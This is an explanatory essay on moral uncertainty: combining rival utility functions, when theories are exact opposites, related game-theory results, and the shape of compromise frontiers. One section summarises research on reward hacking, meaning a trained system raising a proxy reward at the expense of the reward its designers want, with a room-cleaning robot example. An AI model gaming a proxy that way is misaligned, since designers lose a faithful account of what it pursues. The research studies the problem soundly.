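# When rival hypotheses about what is valuable can be reconciled, and when they are exact opposites

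## What is the problem of choosing between candidate utility functions?

A person can know exactly what each of her choices will bring about and still not know which result is best. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they ask how someone should act when she thinks any of several theories of value could be right. Each theory can be represented as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and she has to choose without knowing which function is right. Whether any option does well on all the functions depends on which functions she is considering.

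Suppose a donor has £1,000 and is considering two charities, one that hands out malaria nets and one that campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is unsure between a theory on which only human welfare matters and a theory on which only suffering on farms matters. She could compromise by giving £500 to each charity, but whether this is better than choosing one at random depends partly on how much each charity can do with the first £500. If the first £500 achieves 80% of what the full sum would, an even split achieves 80% of what is possible on either theory. If every pound does as much as the one before it, an even split achieves half, which is also the average result of tossing a coin for the whole £1,000.

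In a second case, the world needs more people according to one theory and fewer according to the other. One charity raises the birth rate and the other lowers it, and they are equally effective. If the donor splits £1,000 evenly between them, the donations cancel out and the birth rate doesn't change.

### Scores, lotteries and the Pareto frontier

A utility function, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense, gives every outcome a number such that the better of two gambles, or "lotteries", is always the one with the higher average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the averaging with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. One is certain to cure it partially. Of the other two, one cures it completely and one kills the patient, but she cannot tell which is which.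 If death scores −100, a full cure 100 and a partial cure 90, each risky drug averages 0 and the safe one 90.

In the donor's first case, suppose the human-welfare theory scores 0 when the hens get everything, 1 when the nets get everything and 0.8 for an even division. The 0.8 means that, according to the theory, an even division is as good as an 80% chance that the nets get the full sum and a 20% chance that they get nothing. The score need not be proportional to lives saved. A theory may assign less than twice the utility to twice the welfare, which amounts to caution about risk.

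The zero and the unit of such a function are arbitrary. Multiplying the donor's scores by 10 and adding 3 gives 3, 11 and 13. A coin toss between the extremes now scores 8, still below the even division's 11, and every other ranking is unchanged too. The ratios between differences also stay the same, so the step from nothing to an even division is still four times the step from there to the full sum. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this an interval scale. The multiplier has to be positive, because a negative one reverses the ranking and produces a different candidate, the exact opposite of the first.

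The agent's credence in a candidate is the probability she gives to its being the right one. She can assign such a probability even though moral truths, if there are any, are not a matter of chance. The digits of pi are not a matter of chance either, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should give a probability of one tenth to its being a 7, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

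The option set contains everything the agent can actually choose, including lotteries. Suppose the donor has three basic options, scored first for human welfare and second for farm suffering: giving everything to nets (1, 0), dividing the money evenly (0.8, 0.8), and giving everything to hens (0, 1). A fair coin toss between the two extremes scores (0.5, 0.5). The Pareto frontier consists of the options from which no candidate's score can rise without another's falling. All three basic options are on it, but the coin toss is not, because dividing the money evenly scores higher on both counts. The even division is a compromise if the baseline is the coin toss, since both scores rise, but not if the baseline is giving everything to nets, since the human-welfare score falls from 1 to 0.8. A claim that an option is a compromise therefore needs to specify the baseline.

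The value of the coin toss also depends on when it is judged. Ex ante, before the coin lands, the toss is worth 0.5 under each candidate. Ex post, it is worth 1 under one and 0 under the other. The same distinction applies to what an agent knows about the candidates themselves. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. One possible reward function pays for every turn the robot spends on the left-hand square, the other for every turn on the right-hand one, and the robot does not know which is correct. Moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle. A maximiser of either reward would therefore endorse a rule of going to the square with the more likely reward and staying there, if it did not yet know which reward was more likely to be correct, and each had the same chance of being the more likely one. Once the probabilities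 are known, a maximiser of the less likely reward has reason to object.

### The likeliest theory, or a weighted sum

Under the simplest rule, usually called My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the theory she has most credence in. The standard objection is that this ignores how much is at stake. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 75% credence in a theory on which fish do not matter morally, which scores the fish curry 10 and the tofu curry 5. He has 25% credence in a theory on which fish do matter, which scores the fish curry −90 and the tofu curry 5. Under My Favourite Theory, Devon should choose the fish curry, even if the −90 were −90,000.

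The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival follows utilitarianism. If she then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she follows the rival instead. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves everyone with almost no credence in their favourite theory. An agent with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of a more egalitarian view would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 variants agree that she should do something else.

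The usual alternative is a weighted sum. Multiply each candidate's score by its credence, add the results, and choose the option with the largest total:

p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a)

Moral philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Devon's fish curry has an expected choiceworthiness of −15 and his tofu 5, so he buys the tofu. He would do the same as long as his credence in the theory on which fish count was above 5%. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness is not the best option according to any of the theories. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. Susan is sure that total welfare is what matters, but she thinks it equally likely that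 a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all.

| | Only humans count | Chimpanzees count equally | Weighted sum at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories. It still has the highest total if her credence in the humans-only theory is between about 4% and 98%.

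Her sum works because both theories measure welfare in the same unit and agree about Anne. Functions with arbitrary units can't simply be added together. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, illustrates the problem with two theories that both care only about happiness, one ranking worlds by the total and the other by the average. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times x, while the average would fall by x/2. If these figures are used without rescaling, the policy wins unless the odds in favour of the average view exceed 12 billion to one. Multiplying the average view's scores by some large number would help, but neither theory determines which number to use. Christian Tarsney answers that theories with enough principles in common, as Susan's have, often do supply a precise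 exchange rate. This is a good answer for related theories, but a weaker one for a utilitarian who is half persuaded by Kant. When the theories have no shared ground, the agent needs a normalisation, which is a rule that puts the functions on a common scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares several such rules.

### Where the question comes from

Catholic theologians argued from the sixteenth century onwards about what to do when authorities disagree on a moral matter, but the modern discussion is recent. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) and Jacob Ross's "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006) both defend versions of the weighted sum. In 2020 MacAskill and colleagues counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the subject at length. They use the weighted sum where theories share a scale and depart from it where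 they don't. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) instead treats the choice as a bargaining problem between theories, and other writers have proposed a parliament in which the theories are represented.

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda has a machine infer what a person prefers and combine the results into one utility function. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, covers this agenda. While doing this, the machine holds several candidate utility functions at once. In his 2019 post, Armstrong distinguishes rewards that merely compete for limited resources from antagonistic ones, such as keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, the view that only the reduction of suffering counts. He expects extreme outcomes to be more dangerous when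 rewards are antagonistic.

### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

Some philosophers think this whole project is mistaken. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that if what a person ought to do depends on her moral credences, then someone certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. A person who does what she ought to do, given her state of mind, is not to blame, so a firmly held false view would excuse whatever it led to. Harman denies that it does. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught his son. After hearing some speeches about the proper place of women, he gives 10% credence to the claim that teaching her would be a grave wrong. A stakes-sensitive rule could require him to break his promise. Harman says he should teach her despite his doubts, because what he ought to do depends on the moral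 truth and his beliefs about non-moral facts.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, grants that it is wrong to bake a cake with syrup from a bottle that might contain arsenic. He denies that it is wrong in the same way to eat a steak when one is nearly sure, and correct, that eating meat is permissible. He argues that someone who avoids the steak only because eating it might be wrong cares about rightness as such instead of the things that make acts right, a motive he finds unattractive and fetishistic. Hedden adds that some facts about the world can be impossible for anyone to know, whereas moral truths can in principle be reached by reflection, so there is less reason to give moral ignorance special treatment.

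The main reply is that these views leave the uncertain person without advice. On Harman's account, Susan should give the whole vial to whichever patient the true theory favours, but she does not know which theory is true. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that someone who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but cannot tell what that is, can only aim at her best try and needs a standard for what counts as one. In Bob's case, he holds that the relevant probabilities are the ones the moral claims deserve, not the father's own degrees of confidence, and he puts the probability of a claim about women's "proper role" at roughly zero. Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, contends that Harman's argument defeats only a small group of views that nobody defends. On the fetishism objection, MacAskill and colleagues see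 no conflict between caring about people's suffering and caring whether one is acting rightly, and think a decent person does both.

They give another case that is hard to answer. Sophie is sure she should not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She cannot say whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If she may act only on the first kind of doubt, she ought to go to some trouble to find out which kind she has before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

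Harman may well be right that a sincere false conviction does not excuse wrongdoing, but that is a claim about blame, and one can accept it and still want a rule for Susan. The objection also hardly applies to Armstrong's machine, which is mostly uncertain about what people in fact want.

### A single quantity and two opposite scores

The simplest version of the conflict involves a single number x between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that goes to the first of two charities, or the setting of a policy between two extremes. One candidate utility function gives the outcome a score of x, and its opposite gives it 1 − x. The agent assigns credence p to the first candidate and 1 − p to the second.

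The second function is the first multiplied by −1, plus 1. The added constant carries no meaning, so the second candidate is just the first with its sign flipped. Increasing x by 0.1 anywhere on the scale raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. Plotted against each other, the two scores form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and every point on the line is on the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same downward-sloping line whenever two theories rank two options in opposite orders and the agent may also choose lotteries between them.

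So theories can fit the pattern without condemning each other. The donor's choice between nets and hens fits it whenever every pound does equal good and she spends the whole sum, although neither of her theories counts the other charity as harmful. A rule for acting under uncertainty about value has to take p and return a value of x, or a lottery over several values.

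## When do utility functions have nothing at all to agree on?

If one candidate utility function gives each outcome a score of x and another gives it 1 − x, the two are exact opposites, and no change raises both scores. Two candidates agree about a pair of lotteries if both give the same lottery a strictly higher score. If the agent can choose any lottery, and neither candidate gives every lottery the same score, only exact opposites agree about no pair of lotteries.

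### The result for two candidates

If two candidate utility functions, U and V, each score some outcomes higher than others, and every lottery over the outcomes is available, then either U and V agree about some pair of lotteries, or V = −aU + b for some positive number a and some number b.

For every two lotteries L and M, the proof plots a point showing how a move from M to L changes the scores given by U and V. The change in U is on the horizontal axis and the change in V is on the vertical axis. U and V agree about something exactly when at least one point falls in the top right quarter of the graph, where both changes are positive.

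The resulting set of points is symmetric about zero, because moving from L back to M reverses the sign of both changes. If (0.3, −0.1) is in the set, so is (−0.3, 0.1). The set also contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose moving from M to L gives one point and moving from M′ to L′ gives another. Moving from a fair coin toss between M and M′ to a fair coin toss between L and L′ then gives the point halfway between them, because the score of a lottery is an average. Biased coins give the other points on the line.

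Now suppose the set contains two points that are not on the same line through zero. By symmetry it also contains their negatives, and the four points are the corners of a parallelogram that surrounds zero. The set contains the whole parallelogram, including the part in the top right quarter, so U and V agree about something.

Otherwise, all the points are on one line through zero. This line can't be horizontal or vertical, because then V or U would be constant. If it slopes upwards, U and V rank all lotteries the same way, so they agree about every pair between which they are not indifferent. If it slopes downwards, with slope −a, every change in U comes with a change in V that is −a times as large. Measuring these changes from a fixed reference outcome gives V = −aU + b, so U and V are exact opposites.

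The donor's first case shows why the lotteries matter. Her two theories rank nets, an even division and hens in opposite orders, so they disagree about every pair of basic options. They agree on something only once the coin toss is included, since both prefer the even division to it. If dividing the money were wasteful and scored only (0.3, 0.3), both would prefer the coin toss. They have nothing to agree on only if the even division's two scores add up to exactly 1.

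### Strictly competitive games

Game theorists have a version of this result for two players. A game is strictly competitive if any change in strategies that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. It is zero-sum if their payoffs always add up to zero. In a 1987 survey, Robert Aumann asserted that a two-person game is strictly competitive exactly when a suitable choice of utility functions makes it zero-sum, but he gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) found no proof elsewhere and gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

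They call the version proved above a "straightforward weaker fact". Their theorem is harder because players in a game randomise separately. If two players each toss a coin to choose between two moves, all four combinations are equally likely. Without a shared coin, they cannot both play their first move half the time and both play their second move the other half. Strict competitiveness therefore applies only to lotteries that independent players can produce. Blending two of these usually gives a lottery they cannot produce, so the step in the proof that fills in the line between two points no longer works. A person acting under moral uncertainty makes the whole choice herself and can use any lottery, so the easier result is enough for her.

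One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues uses little more than averages. It starts with a table of the first player's payoffs and a table of the second player's losses, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the 1s are in the same cells of both tables, and so are the 0s. Suppose the tables differ somewhere, and consider the cell where they differ most. The players can mix their moves so that the first player's expected payoff equals the payoff in that cell, using a mixture that includes a cell containing a 1. The second player's expected loss must then equal the loss in that cell too, or switching between the mixture and the cell would break strict competitiveness. The average difference between the tables over the mixture would therefore equal the largest difference. But the mixture includes a cell where the difference is zero, so the average must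 be smaller. This contradiction shows that the rescaled tables are identical.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem from finite lists of moves to any convex set of strategies, provided that expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. They also point out a gap in Aumann's wording. The definition has to require opposition over mixtures of outcomes, because opposition over the outcomes themselves doesn't generally imply it, as the donor's three options show. Aumann reasoned that it did, since players can randomise.

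The term "zero-sum" can mislead. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, a blog post on game theory, uses the game of matching pennies, in which Alice wins if two coins match and Bob wins if they don't. If the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, the scores always add up to 1. Multiplying Alice's scores by 100 doesn't change the game, but the total is now 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob does. However the scores are rescaled, the outcomes still lie on a downward-sloping line when Alice's score is plotted against Bob's. People also call a contest zero-sum when it only moves money or power from one side to the other, but that doesn't make the two sides' utility functions opposites. For example, the donor's budget is zero-sum in pounds, since each pound for nets is a pound less for hens, yet her two theories agree that dividing it is better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets it all.

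### Near-opposites

Even a tiny change to either theory can end exact opposition. Let x be the size of a country's population and y the quality of its street lighting, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One theory scores outcomes by U = x and the other by V = −x + ey, where e is a very small number. The theories are exact opposites if e is zero, but not if e is 0.001, so in that case the theorem implies that they agree about something.

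U and V do have something to agree on, but it is worth very little. U gives no weight to street lighting and V gives it a tiny weight, so the only way to raise both scores is to improve the lighting and increase the population very slightly. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, the agent could move to x = 0.5005 and y = 1. Each score would rise by 0.0005, on a scale with a range of about 1. No other change does much better, because U and V add up to ey, so their gains can never total more than 0.001.

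Now suppose both theories weight lighting as heavily as population, so that U = x + y and V = −x + y. Perfect lighting with no change in population then raises each score by 1, half of its full range. In both cases, the theorem shows only that the theories agree about something. How much each score could rise depends on the shape of the theories' preferences.

A proof that two theories are not exact opposites is weak evidence that a useful compromise exists. Few moral theories are likely to be opposites over all possible outcomes. Someone who wants a larger population and someone who wants a smaller one can usually agree that the people who already exist should not be in pain. But if a decision affects population and hardly anything else, they are nearly opposites for that decision. Game theorists also find it useful to treat near-opposition as a category. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025)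 defines a class of games between zero-sum games and general games, and solves them faster by turning each into a sequence of zero-sum games.

### Three or more candidates

With more candidates, the question becomes whether any change raises every score at once. The answer comes from a theorem about linear inequalities that Gordan proved in 1873, which Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, sets out in lecture notes for economists. Applied to candidates U₁ to Uₙ and a finite list of outcomes, it implies that no change between lotteries raises every score exactly when there are weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and not all zero, for which

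w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o)

is the same for every outcome o.

Half of this is easy to see. If the weighted sum is constant, no change can raise every score, because that would also raise the sum.

For the other half, we can plot each change between lotteries as a point with one coordinate per candidate. As before, the points are symmetric about zero and include the line segment between any two of them, so scaling them gives a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through zero. If this space never enters the region where all coordinates are positive, a flat wall through zero can separate it from that region. Every change must then lie within the wall, because otherwise either the change or its opposite would be on the same side as the positive region. The weights are the coordinates of the direction perpendicular to the wall, pointing towards the positive region. None of them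 is negative, because the whole positive region is on that side.

For two candidates, this reduces to the earlier result. If both weights are positive, rearranging the constant sum shows that each candidate is a constant plus a negative multiple of the other. If one weight is zero, the other candidate must be constant.

Suppose the donor is now considering a third charity, which restores forests, and must give her whole £1,000 to one of the three. She also has some credence in a third theory, on which only wild nature matters. Each theory assigns 1 to the charity it favours and 0 to the other two.

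| | Human welfare | Farm suffering | Wild nature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to nets | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All to hens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All to forests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery with equal chances | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A lottery's three scores are its three probabilities, so they always add up to 1 and can't all rise. Yet no two of the theories are opposites. The human-welfare and farm-suffering theories both rank a coin toss between nets and hens above giving everything to forests, since each score rises from 0 to 0.5. Any other two theories agree about a similar change, and the remaining theory's score always falls. Checking the theories only in pairs would therefore miss the conflict among all three.

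Small changes to the scores do not remove this conflict. If the human-welfare theory gave the hens' charity 0.1 instead of 0, weights of 1, 0.9 and 1 would still produce a constant total. But adding an option can remove it. Suppose the donor may also divide the money three ways, and this scores 0.6 on every theory. The original three options require equal weights, which give the division a total of 1.8 and each original option a total of 1. No weights now give every option the same total, so some change must raise all three scores, such as replacing the equal lottery with the three-way division.

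If each outcome is plotted by its scores under three theories, three outcomes always lie on a plane, but a fourth usually falls outside it. When it does, changes between lotteries can go in any direction, including one that is better according to all three theories. The same holds for any number of theories. If there are more outcomes than theories, they can lack any agreement only if the scores line up in a special way. This can happen for a good reason, such as when more of a quantity is better according to one theory and worse according to another.

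We can also construct such a case deliberately. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that any two-player game can become part of a zero-sum game with three players. Similarly, we can take any two moral theories U and V and add a third that scores each outcome −(U + V), so that the three scores always total zero. This third theory is artificial, since it counts every combined gain for the others as a loss, but it shows that adding one theory can be enough to rule out unanimity.

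### Opposites among other candidates

Some of Gordan's weights may be zero. Suppose the donor has credence in three theories. On the first it is better to have more people, on the second it is better to have fewer, and on the third only hens matter. The first two are exact opposites, so weights of 1, 1 and 0 make the weighted total constant, and no change is strictly better on all three theories. One pair of exact opposites is enough to rule out a change that is strictly better on every theory, however many other theories there are, because the others can all have a weight of zero.

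The donor can still help hens without affecting the birth rate, which raises one score and leaves the other two the same. To rule out improvements like this, where at least one score rises and none falls, all the weights have to be positive. This is the condition for every available lottery to be on the Pareto frontier. Border attributes this version of the result to Stiemke, who proved it in 1915. The donor's three theories don't meet this condition, because the welfare of hens can vary while the population stays the same.

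Some methods for combining preferences require at least one unanimous judgement. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) assumes that there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, a condition it calls minimal agreement. It puts the utility functions on a common scale by setting the worse lottery to 0 and the better to 1. An agent whose candidate utility functions include exact opposites has no such pair of lotteries, so she can't set a scale this way. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) explains Harsanyi's result that an expected-utility maximiser who respects unanimous indifference must rank options by some weighted sum of the utility functions. If her weights make that sum constant, she is indifferent between all her options.

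### How a small option set creates opposition

When the agent has only two basic options and two theories rank them in opposite orders, all the available scores lie on a downward-sloping line. The theories are then exact opposites for this decision, whatever else they have in common.

For example, if Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, can't split the drug, she can only choose between treating Anne, which scores (50, 50), and treating Charlotte, which scores (0, 100). The second theory's score is then always 100 minus the first's, although both theories value Anne's welfare equally. Splitting the drug scores (49, 98), far from the line through the other two options, and both theories prefer it to a coin toss between the patients, which scores (25, 75). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point with two theories whose favourite options each score 1 on one theory and 0 on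 the other, and a third option that scores 0.7 on both.

Adding the option of pouring the drug down the sink would also take the theories off the line. It scores 0 on both, so both theories rank it below treating Anne. This agreement doesn't help Susan, who was not going to pour the drug away. Agreement about a pair of lotteries is useful only if she might otherwise have chosen the worse one. If her choice is on the Pareto frontier, no alternative is better on both theories, however much they agree about other options.

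Constraints can have the same effect when there are infinitely many options. In research on optimisation with several goals, "complete efficiency" means that every available option is on the Pareto frontier. *Complete efficiency and the initialization of algorithms for multiple objective programming* suggests that this may be more common than people had thought, especially when the set of options has no interior. The donor's options are completely efficient if every pound does equal good and she must spend the whole sum on nets and hens. If she may keep some of the money, her options fill a triangle instead of a line, and at any point inside the triangle she can give more to both charities.

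Research on machine learning contains the same theorem with one sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trying to increase a numerical reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train a system on a proxy for the reward its designers really want. They call the two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two unhackable rewards must rank the policies identically unless one is constant. If we multiply the proxy by −1, the theorem says that two rewards must rank the policies in exactly opposite orders if no change of policy raises both, again unless one is constant.

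They also show that this fails when there are finitely many policies. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room, and the proxy ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and none of them beats another on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. This means that if one candidate utility function is the true reward and the other is the negative of the proxy, no policy scores higher than another on both. The two candidates still aren't exact opposites, because cleaning the kitchen raises the first score and leaves the second unchanged.

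Allowing the robot to randomise shows what the two candidates agree about. Suppose it can choose a policy that cleans the attic with 90% probability and never cleans anything else. This policy scores 0.9 on the first candidate and −0.9 on the second. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and 0, which is better on both. Skalse and colleagues prove that cases like the robot's always exist when there are finitely many policies and at least two lead to different behaviour. For any reward, there is another, non-constant reward that never reverses the order of any two policies but doesn't give exactly the same ranking. To find one, they gradually alter the original reward until two policies that originally had different scores become tied, and stop before the order of any pair reverses.

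The theorem can hold even when the option set doesn't contain every lottery. For example, a robot without a memory can choose a direction at random at every step in a hallway, but it can't choose one at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for such robots. It also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. In each case the robot can still adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction, so any two rewards agree about some change unless they are exact opposites or one of them is constant.

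## What kinds of preferences make a good compromise possible?

Two candidate utility functions that are not exact opposites agree about something, but that agreement may be worth very little. We can see how much a compromise could achieve by plotting one candidate's score against the other's and looking at the shape of the Pareto frontier.

### Three shapes of frontier

The donor's choice between nets (1, 0), hens (0, 1) and an even division can produce a frontier with any of three shapes. If an even division scores (0.8, 0.8), the frontier bulges outward, and dividing the money achieves most of what is possible on either theory. If it scores (0.5, 0.5), the frontier is straight, and dividing the money is no better than tossing a coin. If it scores (0.3, 0.3), the frontier has a gap between the extremes that only a lottery can fill, and the donor still ends up funding only nets or only hens.

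The frontier bulges outward if the first pounds given to each charity do the most good, and it is straight if every pound does equal good. A gap appears if returns increase. For example, if a charity needs £800 to open a clinic, £500 may achieve almost nothing. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a more exotic case in which someone believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter would make a brain worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it, so this person would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

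Tomasik's main example has an outward bulge. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even chance of winning is worth 50 to both. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes both sides would value this at about 60. The arithmetic is the same for one person who gives each view 50% credence.

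Tomasik is too optimistic in expecting an outward bulge whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites. If dividing the donor's money scores (0.3, 0.3), her theories are not exact opposites, yet the best she can do is still on the straight line between the extremes.

### The highest level both can reach

A simple measure captures the size of the bulge. Rescale each candidate's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Then find the highest level that both scores can reach together, allowing lotteries:

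max over options a of min(U(a), V(a))

This level is never below 0.5, because a coin toss between the two candidates' favourite options gives each candidate its best score half of the time and at least 0 otherwise. For exact opposites the level is exactly 0.5, since their rescaled scores always add up to 1 and one can be above 0.5 only if the other is below it. The donor reaches 0.8 if an even division scores 0.8 for both candidates. Susan, the doctor with one vial, does even better by splitting the drug, which has a rescaled score of 0.98 on the theory that only humans count and 0.96 on the theory that chimpanzees count equally.

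Psychologists who study negotiation use a similar measure. Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Strength*, describe an exercise in which a buyer and a seller agree on prices for iron, coal and sulphur. Each could earn at most $4,000, and settling on the middle price for everything gives each of them $2,000. Because iron matters more to the buyer and coal to the seller, they can trade one for the other and earn $2,600 each, which is 0.65 of the maximum. Unlike the highest common level, the paper's coefficient rises with conflict, from 0 when interests are fully compatible to 1 when they are completely opposed. It is 0.7 for this exercise, and averaged 0.70 across 68 exercises from studies published between 2006 and 2021, with a range from 0.42 to 1. If the middle option is worth half the maximum, as in this exercise, that average corresponds to a highest common level of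 0.65. But experimenters designed these exercises, so the figures reflect how much room for agreement they chose to leave, and are weak evidence about moral theories.

The measure depends on which options are included. Suppose each option scores x on one theory and 1 − x on the other, with x between 0 and 1, so the theories are exact opposites. If we add a catastrophe that scores −9 on both and then rescale, the catastrophe gets 0 and the middle option rises from 0.5 to 0.95 on each theory, although the original conflict is unchanged. So it makes sense to leave out options that nobody would choose on any of the theories before rescaling.

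### Armstrong's squares

*When Goodharting is optimal* contrasts two ways of adding squares to the world of the robot with two possible reward functions. In the original world, a turn on the left square is worth (1, 0) and a turn on the right square is worth (0, 1). Armstrong first adds two squares worth (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). Choosing between the new squares by coin toss yields 0.6 on average on each reward function, compared with 0.5 for the old squares.

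The new squares also help if the robot maximises the weighted sum instead of tossing a coin. Suppose it has slightly more credence in the reward for going left. In the original world it would stay on the left-hand square and score nothing on the other reward. Now it goes to the square worth (0.7, 0.5), and would return to the left-hand square only if its credence in that reward were above 62.5%. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the general point that extreme policies require strong beliefs when the frontier bulges outward.

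Armstrong then considers a world in which the added squares are worth (1.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.5). The same robot goes to the square worth (1.5, −0.1), which Armstrong says punishes the other reward function. But a coin toss between these squares has an expected value of 0.7 on each reward, more than the 0.6 available in the world with the gentler squares. Someone who cared about only one reward, and didn't yet know which one the robot would favour, would therefore prefer the world with the harsher squares. The objection arises only after the robot has chosen a square and one of the rewards is stuck at −0.1.

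Whether −0.1 counts as harm also depends on the baseline. Adding 0.1 to both reward functions changes none of their rankings, but it makes the harsher squares worth (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6), with no negative numbers. Dividing by 1.6 then makes them worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as the left-hand and right-hand squares in the original world. The frontier is equally straight in both worlds, and the highest common level is 0.5 on the rescaled functions. The worlds differ in how their squares compare with the default. Armstrong's default is that the robot makes no effort to raise or lower either reward, which scores (0, 0) before rescaling. Going to the left-hand square leaves the other reward at its default level, while going to the square worth (1.5, −0.1) pushes it below that level.

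Armstrong originally called this kind of interaction negative-sum. A reader objected that the scores for a harsher square add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for a gentler one, and that changing the default would shift both totals by the same amount. The reader suggested checking instead whether the lower of the two scores falls below the default. Armstrong agreed that the term was wrong and corrected the post.

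The post explains the contrast by the shape of the frontier. If the frontier is rounded, intermediate outcomes partly satisfy every reward function, and small errors do little damage. A small error can send the outcome to one end or the other if the frontier is flat. Armstrong thinks flat frontiers are more common when rewards are antagonistic than when they only compete for resources. But a flat frontier doesn't imply that anyone is harmed, since the frontier in the original world is also flat and neither reward falls below its default there.

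In a comment that he later withdrew, Armstrong also distinguished weak conflicts, where raising one reward makes it harder to raise the other from a fixed budget, from strong conflicts, where raising one reward lowers the other. He wrote that diminishing returns reduce the impact of weak conflicts but can't solve strong ones. Diminishing returns can't solve a conflict between exact opposites, but they do make some other strong conflicts much milder.

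### Mirrored pairs

Let x be the size of a population on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose its value is √x on one theory. A larger population is always better on this theory, but each increase adds less value than the one before. On two possible rival theories, a smaller population is always better. The value is √(1 − x) on the first rival and −√x on the second, which becomes 1 − √x when we add 1 to put it on the same scale.

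| Population x | √x | Rival scoring √(1 − x) | Rival scoring 1 − √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theories that score a population of x as √x and √(1 − x) are a mirrored pair. They favour opposite ends of the scale, and each has diminishing returns as the population moves towards the end it favours. A population of 0.5 scores 0.71 on both theories, while a coin toss between the extremes has an expected score of 0.5 on both. The theories that score a population as √x and −√x are exact opposites. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the highest score they can both reach is 0.5, at a population of 0.25, and a coin toss between the extremes gives the same expected score.

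The difference comes from how much each rival loses when the population first starts to grow. An increase from 0 to 0.1 raises √x by 0.32 but lowers √(1 − x) by only 0.05, because with diminishing returns the last step towards a theory's ideal adds little value. The same increase lowers −√x by 0.32, exactly as much as it raises √x. Flipping a theory's sign turns its steepest gains into the steepest losses, so diminishing returns can't create room for compromise between exact opposites.

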